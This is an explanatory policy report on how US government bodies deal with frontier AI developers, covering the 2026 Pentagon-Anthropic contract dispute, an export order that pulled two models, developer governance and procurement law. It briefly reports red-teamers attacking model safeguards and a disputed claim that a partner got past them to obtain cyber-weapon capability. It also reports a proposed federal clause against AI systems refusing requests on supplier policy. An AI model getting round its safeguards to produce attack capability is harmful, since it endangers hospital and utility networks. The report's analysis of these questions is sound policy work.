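# Institutional models for the relationship between governments and frontier AI developers

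## Frontier AI developers, governments and three familiar categories

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. These models write software, analyze documents and find security flaws in computer systems. Governments want them for much the same reasons that businesses do, and also for military and intelligence work. Because the same abilities can do harm, a government that buys a model may also test it for dangers, write laws that bind its developer, or order the developer to cut off some users.

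An institutional model is a lasting arrangement that determines who makes which decisions, on what evidence, and who can review them. Governments have long had such arrangements for other industries they depend on, most of which treat a company as a contractor, a partner or a regulated entity. Frontier AI developers currently deal with public authorities in the United States in all three roles.

### The developers

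The number of frontier developers depends on the definition, but it is small under any of them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, counts both the companies with the most computing power and companies with less whose models compete worldwide, such as the leading Chinese laboratories. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), the five companies with the most computing capacity in 2025 and 2026 are all American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Epoch AI based this judgment on partial evidence, since developers rarely disclose which chips they have. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) also puts the number of frontier developers at roughly five.

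The number of Chinese frontier developers is harder to determine. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* refers to six leading Chinese firms, which together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Whether they count as frontier developers depends on how close to the leading models a developer must be. In October 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai had the strongest open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. It matched the level that the best closed models had reached six or seven months earlier.

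Cost largely explains why there are so few frontier AI developers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing power from cloud companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which also owns a competing developer.

Legislators need a more precise definition than "at or near the highest capability." California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Its strictest requirements apply to "large" frontier developers, which the National Law Review describes as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. An earlier version of the bill set that figure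 at $100 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Legislators also removed a power for the state's attorney general to adjust the definition by regulation, and instead told the state's technology department to recommend changes each year. The definition will need updating because, as computing gets cheaper, more companies will cross a fixed number of operations without coming any closer to the frontier.

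### The US government bodies

No single American agency is responsible for frontier AI developers. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is primarily a customer. Rosen recounts in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that the department awarded Anthropic a $200 million contract in July 2025. The department can also issue a supply-chain risk designation, a finding that a supplier endangers national security, which bars the supplier from some or all government work. Rosen notes that until 2026 the department had used the statute behind that power against vendors with links to foreign adversaries, such as the Chinese telecoms company Huawei.

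The National Security Agency (NSA) is the Defense Department's electronic intelligence agency. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), its director uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models." A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order may not be read as authorizing a compulsory license. Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the director both sets the threshold and applies it, with no outside check for mistakes. The NSA reportedly uses frontier models too. Elly Rostoum, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, points out that it was said to be using Anthropic's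 Mythos model while the Pentagon was treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the body that tests frontier models outside the classified world. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump had ordered the executive branch on September 29 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence," according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page. Most writing about the center uses the older name.

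CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of what their models could contribute to cyberattacks or to biological and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. CAISI announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. These five companies are the same as Epoch AI's five, except that Microsoft replaces Meta. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes the May agreements as a sharp change of course for an administration that had put speed ahead of safeguards.

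CAISI is small, and Congress has not written its responsibilities into law, a gap discussed in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, and in November 2026 it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would answer to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Critics fear that officials could soften the center's findings to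 suit the industry, while others expect the move to bring it more influence and perhaps more money.

The same department also controls exports, and companies must comply with those controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used this power against Anthropic in June 2026. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes the result as a licensing regime in all but name. Amazon took its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, although his department does not oversee AI testing. Bessent and Cairncross disagreed over which of them should lead the response.

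Congress could change most of this by funding the agencies, setting their duties in statute and passing general rules for developers. So far it has passed no such rules. The European Union, California and New York regulate the development of frontier models, but the federal government does not, as Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains. Courts become involved when a company challenges an agency's action. In September 2026 a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, as Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports. Two months later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case.

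### Contractor, partner and regulated entity

A contractor is a company that supplies the government with goods or services on agreed terms. For example, an air force that needs a transport plane specifies the range, the load and the number of planes it wants, and invites bids. It signs with one bidder, sends its own pilots to test the first aircraft, and pays as the planes arrive. If they come late or fail the tests, the air force can withhold payment, end the contract and turn to another manufacturer. Once the air force owns the planes, it alone decides which missions they fly, though the manufacturer may continue to supply parts and repairs.

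A partner is a company that cooperates with the government voluntarily, usually under an agreement that either side may leave. For example, several manufacturers and a public laboratory might form a research consortium, pooling staff and money to find out why a certain alloy cracks, because all of them need the answer and none wants to pay for it alone. They agree beforehand who will see the results, and no member can give another orders. A company can leave by giving notice, but it then loses its share of the later findings.

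A regulated entity is a company bound by general rules that a public authority enforces. A bank, for example, needs a license before it can take deposits. It must hold enough capital to absorb losses, under a formula that also applies to its competitors, and open its books to examiners who can order changes. These rules apply whether or not the bank agrees to them or does business with the government.

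Banking rules of this kind apply to the company as a whole, while other rules apply to a product. The US car-safety regulator, for example, crash-tests vehicles, publishes the results and sets national standards for cars. ABC News contrasts this with the much looser testing of AI models. There is disagreement over which kind of rule is better for AI. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for entity-based regulation, in which statutes cover large developers, as banking law covers banks, rather than particular models or uses.

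What separates the three categories is where the company's obligations come from. A contractor owes what it signed for, and a partner owes what it still consents to. A regulated entity owes what the law demands, and its signature and consent have nothing to do with it. Each category also takes certain facts for granted:

- Contractor: the buyer can specify the product, and can go elsewhere if the supplier disappoints.
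- Partner: the two sides share aims, and either can leave freely.
- Regulated entity: the regulator is independent of the firm, and knows what standard to set.

The three categories depend heavily on these facts. An air force that could buy from only one company would gain little from its right to cancel a contract. If a partner would suffer for leaving, the fact that it stays is weak evidence that it agrees. A bank examiner who relied on the bank for information, staff or money would struggle to find fault with it, and even a fully independent examiner could not judge the bank's safety without some idea of how much capital is enough.

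Whether the assumptions hold for frontier AI is disputed. Rostoum argues in the CEPA article that governments, as buyers, have considerable leverage over defense contractors, drug makers and telecoms companies because alternatives exist, but much less over the few companies able to build frontier models.

The categories describe relationships, so one company can fall into several at once. At the start of 2026, Anthropic was a contractor to the Defense Department, a partner of CAISI under its testing agreement, and a regulated entity in California. A government can also use one relationship to get what it might otherwise seek through another. Whitford (2026), in *US relationship with frontier AI developers takes the spotlight*, observed in May that the Trump administration was using federal contracts to influence developers while it expanded voluntary testing. A developer's obligations to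 government therefore depend on which part of government it is dealing with and under which arrangement.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Until 2026 the overlap caused little open conflict, and the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits on military use when it signed the 2025 contract. On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose (Fried, *Who Governs the Machine?*). On June 2 Trump signed the executive order on voluntary early access to new models. On June 12 the government barred foreign nationals from two newly released Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone until the restriction ended some weeks later. There were also talks that year about a government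 stake in OpenAI. By early December members of Congress had proposed several bills to regulate frontier developers, but none had become law.

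## What governments decide and what developers decide

In 2026 Congress debated frontier AI for months without passing a law, while the Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models off the market in one evening in June. The two bodies follow different procedures, and a company that objects has a very different chance of a hearing with each, so asking whether "the government" should control a model is too vague. The government's powers over AI come from three functions: making general rules, allocating resources and protecting national security.

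### Lawmaking

A law binds everyone it covers, so many people must consider a bill before it becomes law. In Congress, a committee examines and amends it, both chambers vote on the same text, and the president signs or vetoes it. An agency usually writes the detailed rules afterward, and must normally publish a draft and invite comments before the rules take effect. Companies can challenge the statute or the rules in court, and voters can replace the legislators.

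The FRONTIER Act illustrates the pace of federal legislation. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on July 23, 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It would require independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk for frontier developers, with duties that vary by company size. Its sponsors wanted uniform national standards to replace differing state rules. Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). By December 4, Representative Lori Trahan, one of the original cosponsors, had put forward a revised FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts it among three serious bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce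 Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

The proposals' treatment of the states had changed considerably in under five months, which suggests that the debate had some effect. But developers move faster. In late May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 and promised a stronger model within weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic leapfrogs OpenAI with a record $965 billion valuation*). Customers were using the stronger model by June 12.

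Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, argues in Hyperdimensional's *Clawed* that this kind of slowness has led people in Washington who want quick results to stop treating legislation as their first choice. They look for another legal route, often one the president controls, which makes governing more improvised.

Governments can shape a technology even if they make rules slowly. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, gives the example of genetically modified crops. In the 1990s governments decided which organisms could enter the food supply, how to assess the risks, and who had to demonstrate safety beforehand. They did this without building rival research programs or trying to keep up with the laboratories. Kim expects this approach to be harder with AI, because even the developers do not know in advance what a larger model will be able to do.

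### Resource allocation

Governments also steer technology by deciding who gets money and permits, since a company that wants either has to accept the terms. Congress sets budgets each year, and agencies turn them into contracts, grants and computing time on public machines. State regulators and local councils decide where a data center may go and how soon the grid will supply it. The Commerce Department controls exports of advanced chips. Most of these decisions take months or years, and auditors, losing bidders and local voters can contest them.

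The internet shows how much such conditions can achieve. It grew out of ARPANET, a Defense Department network that connected its first four universities in 1969. As Kim recounts, the department's research agency set the agenda, federal agencies defined the protocols, and universities did the technical work with public money. The private firms that arrived in large numbers in the 1990s built on a base the state had designed. Frontier AI has no such base. Companies saw a market early and already had the data, the engineers and much of the computing power. Kim cites Stanford University's AI Index, which attributes nearly 90 percent of the notable models released in 2024 to industry.

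The sums have since grown much larger. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that for 2026 Amazon expects $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is up to $740 billion, mostly for data centers, chips and other infrastructure. At that rate, the four companies spend as much as CAISI's annual $10 million about every seven minutes.

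CAISI's budget pays for testing models, not building them, so the comparison measures the government's capacity to check developers' work rather than compete with it. The federal government as a whole is not short of money, since it is spending roughly $1 trillion on defense this fiscal year, more than the four companies combined. But most of that goes to people, weapons and bases, and a developer that can raise funds elsewhere doesn't have to accept the conditions attached to government money.

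Anthropic can raise funds elsewhere. It collected $65 billion in one round in May, as Nolan reported. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that it had raised $141 billion in all by October, of which it still held $131 billion, and that its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. The Pentagon's $200 million contract came to a little over 1 percent of that quarter's revenue, so the Pentagon had little leverage in withdrawing its money. The supply-chain risk designation, which relied on the government's security powers rather than its budget, was a more serious threat because it also affects the company's dealings with other defense contractors.

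This argument has two limits. First, private money can run out. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX all spent more cash than they generated in the third quarter. On October 30, fears about AI spending helped wipe more than $1 trillion off the value of Nasdaq 100 companies. If investors pulled back, public loans and purchases would matter more. Second, investors cannot supply everything a developer needs, since even one with $131 billion in the bank needs someone's permission to connect a data center to the grid.

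### National security

Security agencies collect secret intelligence, defend networks and issue urgent orders, often to a single company. The Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and the company pulled both models within hours. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the department most likely used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs an export license from that moment on. The department does not have to publish a draft or wait for comments before sending one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department did not publish the order or its reasons. The public could read the letter four days later only because Bloomberg printed it, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

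Review is correspondingly weak. The export-control statute (text on govinfo) exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that normally makes agencies consult the public and lets courts check their reasoning. Companies can still sue on other grounds, and on June 23 Legion Legaltech did, arguing that the department had interpreted its authority too broadly. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the department, which had issued the order, lifted the restrictions a week later after its own review.

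Some of this secrecy is justified, because publishing evidence of an attack can teach others to carry it out or reveal how an agency learned of it. But it also means outsiders cannot tell a sound order from an arbitrary one. Just Security observed that the silence added to speculation that the administration was singling Anthropic out.

Defending networks is a less coercive part of the same work, and the government may depend on the companies for it. Hashim and colleagues report that in December 2026 the National Security Agency urged immediate upgrades to cryptography after disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. They also report that the SI Force, a White House body on AI, gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Such a requirement would normally come from a statute. Congress had been debating audits since the summer, but the White House set its deadline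 without waiting for a vote.

### From research plan to withdrawal

Governments can influence the last steps in a model's life much more easily than the first. A developer's founders and senior researchers begin the process by choosing a research direction. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a public share offering as a plan to "close the loop," that is, to have AI improve AI, and says the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals otherwise. The choice of research direction is arguably the most consequential decision of all, and no general federal law requires a developer to consult anyone about it. Research grants might once have given the state a say, but a company with as much private capital as Anthropic does not need them. Government also loses sight of where the work is heading, which Kim considers as serious as the loss of influence.

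The next step is training, for which executives and the board commit chips, electricity and money, often years ahead. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure in Anthropic's filing, and Mowshowitz puts the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. California's frontier law applies to this step because it covers a developer as soon as it begins a large enough training run. Resource allocation also affects training, which needs chips, land and power. Private suppliers have influence here too, including Amazon, which is also an investor in Anthropic.

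A developer also has to decide what the model should refuse, how it should treat conflicting instructions, and whose interests it should put first. Company staff write rules for this behavior and then train the model to follow them. Anthropic calls its version a constitution. A government customer can bargain over what its own staff may do with a model, as the Pentagon did, but the terms apply only to that contract. A legislature could require developers to publish their rules or could forbid certain behavior for every user.

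Employees may use a model for weeks or months to write code and run experiments before customers see it. Management decides who gets access and for what. A rule that applies only at release does not cover this stage, which is when "closing the loop" would happen. The security function can cover it, as the June order did by including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could lock out some of the researchers best placed to fix the problem that worried the government.

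Anthropic held release authority over Fable 5, meaning the power to decide whether, when and to whom the model became available. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and internal teams spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). This early access gave officials information about the model but no veto over its release. The administration then tried to stop the release and failed, according to an Axios report relayed by 9to5Mac.

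The government did prevail on withdrawal, which was possible because Fable 5 ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. The developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw it in this way, since anyone may already have a copy. Customers can also find it hard to stop using a model. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, cites accounts that US Central Command was still using Claude to identify targets during the strikes on Iran in March 2026. The administration had by then banned Claude across the government, but the military had built it too deeply into classified systems to remove it.

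### Who controls a developer

To say that "the company decides" leaves open who that is. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed on October 26 in order to sell shares to the public, gives an unusually full answer. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must weigh the financial interests of stockholders against the interests of people the company affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Who chooses those directors depends on five classes of stock, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, sets out:

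| Class | Holder | Voting power | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | At most 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |
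| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. The co-founders keep their voting majority even if they give away nearly all their other shares, and lose it only when fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, is supposed to limit the co-founders' power, but Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

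In October four of the trust's five seats were filled. The trustees were Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on security. Some have served in government or advised it, but none represents it on the trust.

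At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints the whole board, and California's attorney general, an elected official, formally oversees the arrangement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026). In that analysis, law professors Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg argue that OpenAI can present a military contract as income for its foundation's charitable work, while Anthropic has to reconcile the same contract with its safety mission. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, has no real equivalent of a body that protects a mission. Elon Musk holds about 42 percent of the rights to SpaceX's cash flow and more than 80 percent of the votes, according to *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026).

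Mission guardians may not be able to resist investors and staff who want something else. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) recounts that Microsoft offered Altman a job, that he was back in charge of OpenAI within a week, and that the directors who had voted to dismiss him eventually left the company. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School express similar skepticism in a paper. According to Fortune (2026), only three companies have ever given such guardians power over investors, and one of them ended in failure while another had already been through a crisis.

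McDonnell and Rozenshtein still see some promise in these structures, partly because Danish companies with foundation owners perform fairly well. They worry most that an impressive-looking trust will lull regulators into doing less. Under the structure described in the Anthropic filing, seven people can outvote every public shareholder. A government official who wants a different decision has to persuade those seven, persuade the trust or use the law.

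### Who has the right to decide

Neither founders nor trustees answer to the people their models affect, and some writers consider this decisive. The Strategist's *Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry*, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, contrasts companies, which sell products and earn returns for investors, with states, which exist to serve all their people. A democratic state is also accountable to those people, which gives it a legitimacy that no company has.

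An article in The Strategist accepts that private development under light regulation works for most products. It argues that AI is different because models that write software may help build their successors, so a small lead could grow until nobody can catch up. Even if several companies survived, it says, together they would hold too much power. In February, the Pentagon's position was that companies make the tool and the military decides how to use it. The article considers this defensible for today's models where civilians oversee the military, but doubts that governments can remain only customers and occasional regulators once AI is used throughout the rest of life.

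Replying in *Clawed*, Ball concedes that a private company probably should not set military policy through a contract, and that the military probably should not sign such a contract. But Ball denies that democratic control is "synonymous with governmental control." The administration had accepted Anthropic's terms in 2025. When it changed its mind, it could have canceled the contract and told its other contractors to avoid such terms. Instead, Ball objects, it turned to the supply-chain risk designation, and Congress had voted on none of this.

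Masley's theory in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* fits Ball's distinction. In a pluralist democracy, people who disagree deeply about how to live each have some control and some veto points, so no group can simply override the others. A company's refusal might then be one veto point among many. Concentrating all of them in the executive branch would make a society less democratic, even under an elected president.

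Both arguments weaken when applied to particular decisions. The Strategist's claim is strong for a statute, which legislators debate in the open and courts can review, but much weaker for the letter of June 12. An elected president's appointee issued that letter, but voters could not judge an order whose reasons they had not seen. The order also cut off customers around the world, who have no vote in American elections. Ball's argument is a good reason not to trust an act just because a government performed it, but it does not make the company's control democratic. A veto point in Masley's sense belongs to the people who have to live with the decision, and the seven co-founders are a very small fraction of those people.

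Conor McGlynn argues in Compact that developers already govern. He draws on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who argued in 1999 that software design regulates people much as law does. Engineers decide what users can and cannot do, and those decisions reflect ideas of right and wrong. The comparison fits AI models well in some respects. A refusal that developers train into a model applies to every user at once, and most users cannot get around it. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, more than most legislatures govern.

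In other respects, the comparison with government fits badly. A developer cannot fine or imprison anyone, and a dissatisfied user can try a rival's model, although this helps less if only a few models are good enough or if all of them refuse the same things. Switching does not protect people who are not users. If an intruder uses a model to attack a hospital's network, the hospital depends on the safeguards of that model's developer, whichever products it uses itself.

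So the claim is partly right. Developers' rules lack a published draft, a vote, and an appeal to someone other than the author, as did the June letter. Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists* describes two fears that correspond to these gaps. One is that a company will become so dominant that no state can regulate it, and the other is that a state will use a powerful model to make opposition impossible. Moving all control from companies to the executive would ease the first fear but worsen the second.

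The opponents agree more than they appear to, and much of their quarrel over legitimacy is about who decides until a legislature acts. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* praises Anthropic's resistance to the Pentagon but objects that the use of AI to choose bombing targets should depend on legislatures, treaties and the public, not on one chief executive's courage. That chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said in February that Congress needed to act, according to Compact. He added that Congress does not move fast, and that Anthropic could meanwhile judge what its models do reliably. Hegseth thought the president should decide in the meantime.

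### The disputed-release case

Suppose that a developer has finished a new model and plans to start selling it in two weeks. Its staff and several outside testers tried to get past the safeguards, found only minor gaps, and judge the model safe to sell. A security agency believes that the model would help intruders break into the networks of hospitals and power companies. Part of the agency's evidence is a demonstration that any skilled tester could repeat. The rest comes from a foreign hacking group's intercepted messages, and showing them to the developer could reveal how the agency obtained them. Both sides are sincere, but the agency knows more than the developer about the attackers and less about the model.

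Five questions separate one institutional model from another:

1. Who can stop the release?
2. On what evidence can they do so, and does anyone outside the agency see the secret part?
3. How fast can they act?
4. Who hears an appeal?
5. Who bears the cost, both of a delay that proves needless and of a release that proves harmful?

An agency that can act within hours will act before anyone has tested its evidence. A full hearing takes time, during which either the model stays off the market or intruders may already be using it. The right balance between speed and scrutiny also depends on how the developer distributes the model. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers a few days after a mistaken release, but if anyone can download the model, no decision after release can recall the copies.

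The dispute over Fable 5 is the nearest real case, although the order came after the release and the two sides disagreed even about the evidence they could discuss. Rozenshtein sets out both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown how to get past the safeguards and obtain something that worked as a cyber weapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or pull the model. Anthropic replied in a statement that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which turned up a few minor flaws that were already known and that other companies' models could also find. No neutral body ruled between the two accounts.

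That case also involved a good deal of ill will. Hegseth cited the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. The hypothetical assumes good faith on both sides, so that any problems it exposes come from the arrangement rather than the people.

The 18 days without the models hurt Anthropic and its customers. If the government was right about the danger, selling the models endangered the owners of vulnerable networks, who had no say in either the release or the recall.

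## Developers as government contractors

A government that buys a model can negotiate, without any new law, how the model works and what officials may do with it. The Pentagon and Anthropic negotiated such terms from the fall of 2025 until early March 2026 without reaching agreement. The dispute led to two court rulings and to a rival agreement between the Pentagon and OpenAI, the main clauses of which are public. These rulings and clauses provide most of the evidence on how well the contractor category fits a frontier developer.

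### How the Pentagon buys

In a standard purchase, the Defense Department writes down what it needs, publishes a request for proposals and compares the bids. Most of the clauses come from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main rulebook for contracts. Some give the government powers that an ordinary customer lacks. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) describes two: the government can order changes to the work, and it can end the contract for its own convenience. In return, the Contract Disputes Act gives the supplier a formal way to make claims. The supplier normally has to keep working while its claim proceeds, and if it wins, the remedy is usually money.

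The Pentagon bought Claude, Anthropic's model, under a different instrument, an "other transaction" agreement, which is a binding contract that most procurement law does not cover. Congress first allowed these agreements in 1989, for research, and later extended them to prototypes and production. *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, says they let the two sides start from a "blank sheet of paper." The aim is to attract companies that would otherwise avoid government work. The Pentagon committed $1.8 billion through these agreements in fiscal year 2016 and more than $18 billion in 2024. In March 2025 the defense secretary made them the default for programs on the Pentagon's software track.

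The main differences appear in two reports by Congress's research service, Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) and Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority*, and in Tillipman's article:

| | Standard contract | Other transaction agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses | The FAR makes many of them mandatory | The parties negotiate them, and may change or omit those on audits, intellectual property, disputes and termination |
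| Choosing a supplier | Formal request for proposals; losing bidders have established routes of protest | White papers or presentations may be enough; rights of protest are narrower and less settled |
| Disputes | The Contract Disputes Act applies | Only the procedure that the parties wrote in |
| Termination | The government may end the contract for convenience | Depends on what the parties agreed |

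If an other transaction agreement has no dispute procedure, the supplier can probably still sue in the Court of Federal Claims, according to training slides from the Public Contracting Institute. But a lawsuit takes time, and the military can keep using the product as it likes in the meantime.

An agreement negotiated from scratch lets a developer seek unusual limits on how a customer uses its model, but it lacks the standard terms that both sides could otherwise rely on when they disagree. Defense officials seem aware of this trade-off. Ten of the 18 weapon programs that GAO examined planned to switch from these agreements to standard contracts for production, partly to get more information about the supplier's costs.

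### Anthropic's agreement and its two restrictions

Anthropic's July 2025 contract was a two-year prototype agreement with a ceiling of $200 million. Military users also had access to Claude through Maven Smart System, a platform that the software company Palantir runs on classified networks. When a developer sells through another contractor, some of the limits on use may be in a commercial agreement that the government never signed.

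The fullest account of the relationship is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on August 27. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the department had cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial policy. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These two restrictions were only contract terms. Anthropic could not see what military users asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping them.

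In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Department of Defense discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department-wide platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI enables kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address.

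Dean Ball's essay *Clawed* distinguishes technical limits from policy limits. A transport plane's maximum load is a technical limit, because it reflects what the plane can safely do. A manufacturer that also forbids flights to a particular country is making foreign policy. Ball notes that contracts routinely restrict how a buyer uses a product. Anthropic's restrictions were unusual because some of them looked like policy.

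Anthropic's two restrictions only partly fit the distinction between technical and policy limits. Anthropic justified the restriction on autonomous weapons mainly on technical grounds, and a more reliable model would weaken the case for it. The restriction on surveillance was mainly about policy, since a more capable model would make mass surveillance easier and so strengthen the objection. But Anthropic also gave a technical reason for it, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

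### The break

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo that gave officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to every contract through which the department buys AI services. The memo also directed them to use models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, later proposed a similar clause that would bar AI systems from refusing requests because of the supplier's discretionary policies.

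A military operation added to the mistrust. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports Anthropic submitted to the court identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the break, Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

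Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the new term. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, although Anthropic was to keep supplying the department for up to six months.

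The formal justification came after the announcement. Michael completed a four-page memo on the risk one business day later, on Monday, March 2, and Hegseth signed the determination on March 3. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote that the two sides were "very close."

### Two statutes, two rulings

Hegseth used two laws. The first, section 3252, dates from 2010 and lets the secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems when there is a risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert them. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines risk more broadly. Congress gave the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, sole power to review orders under the 2018 law, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9, one there and one in California.

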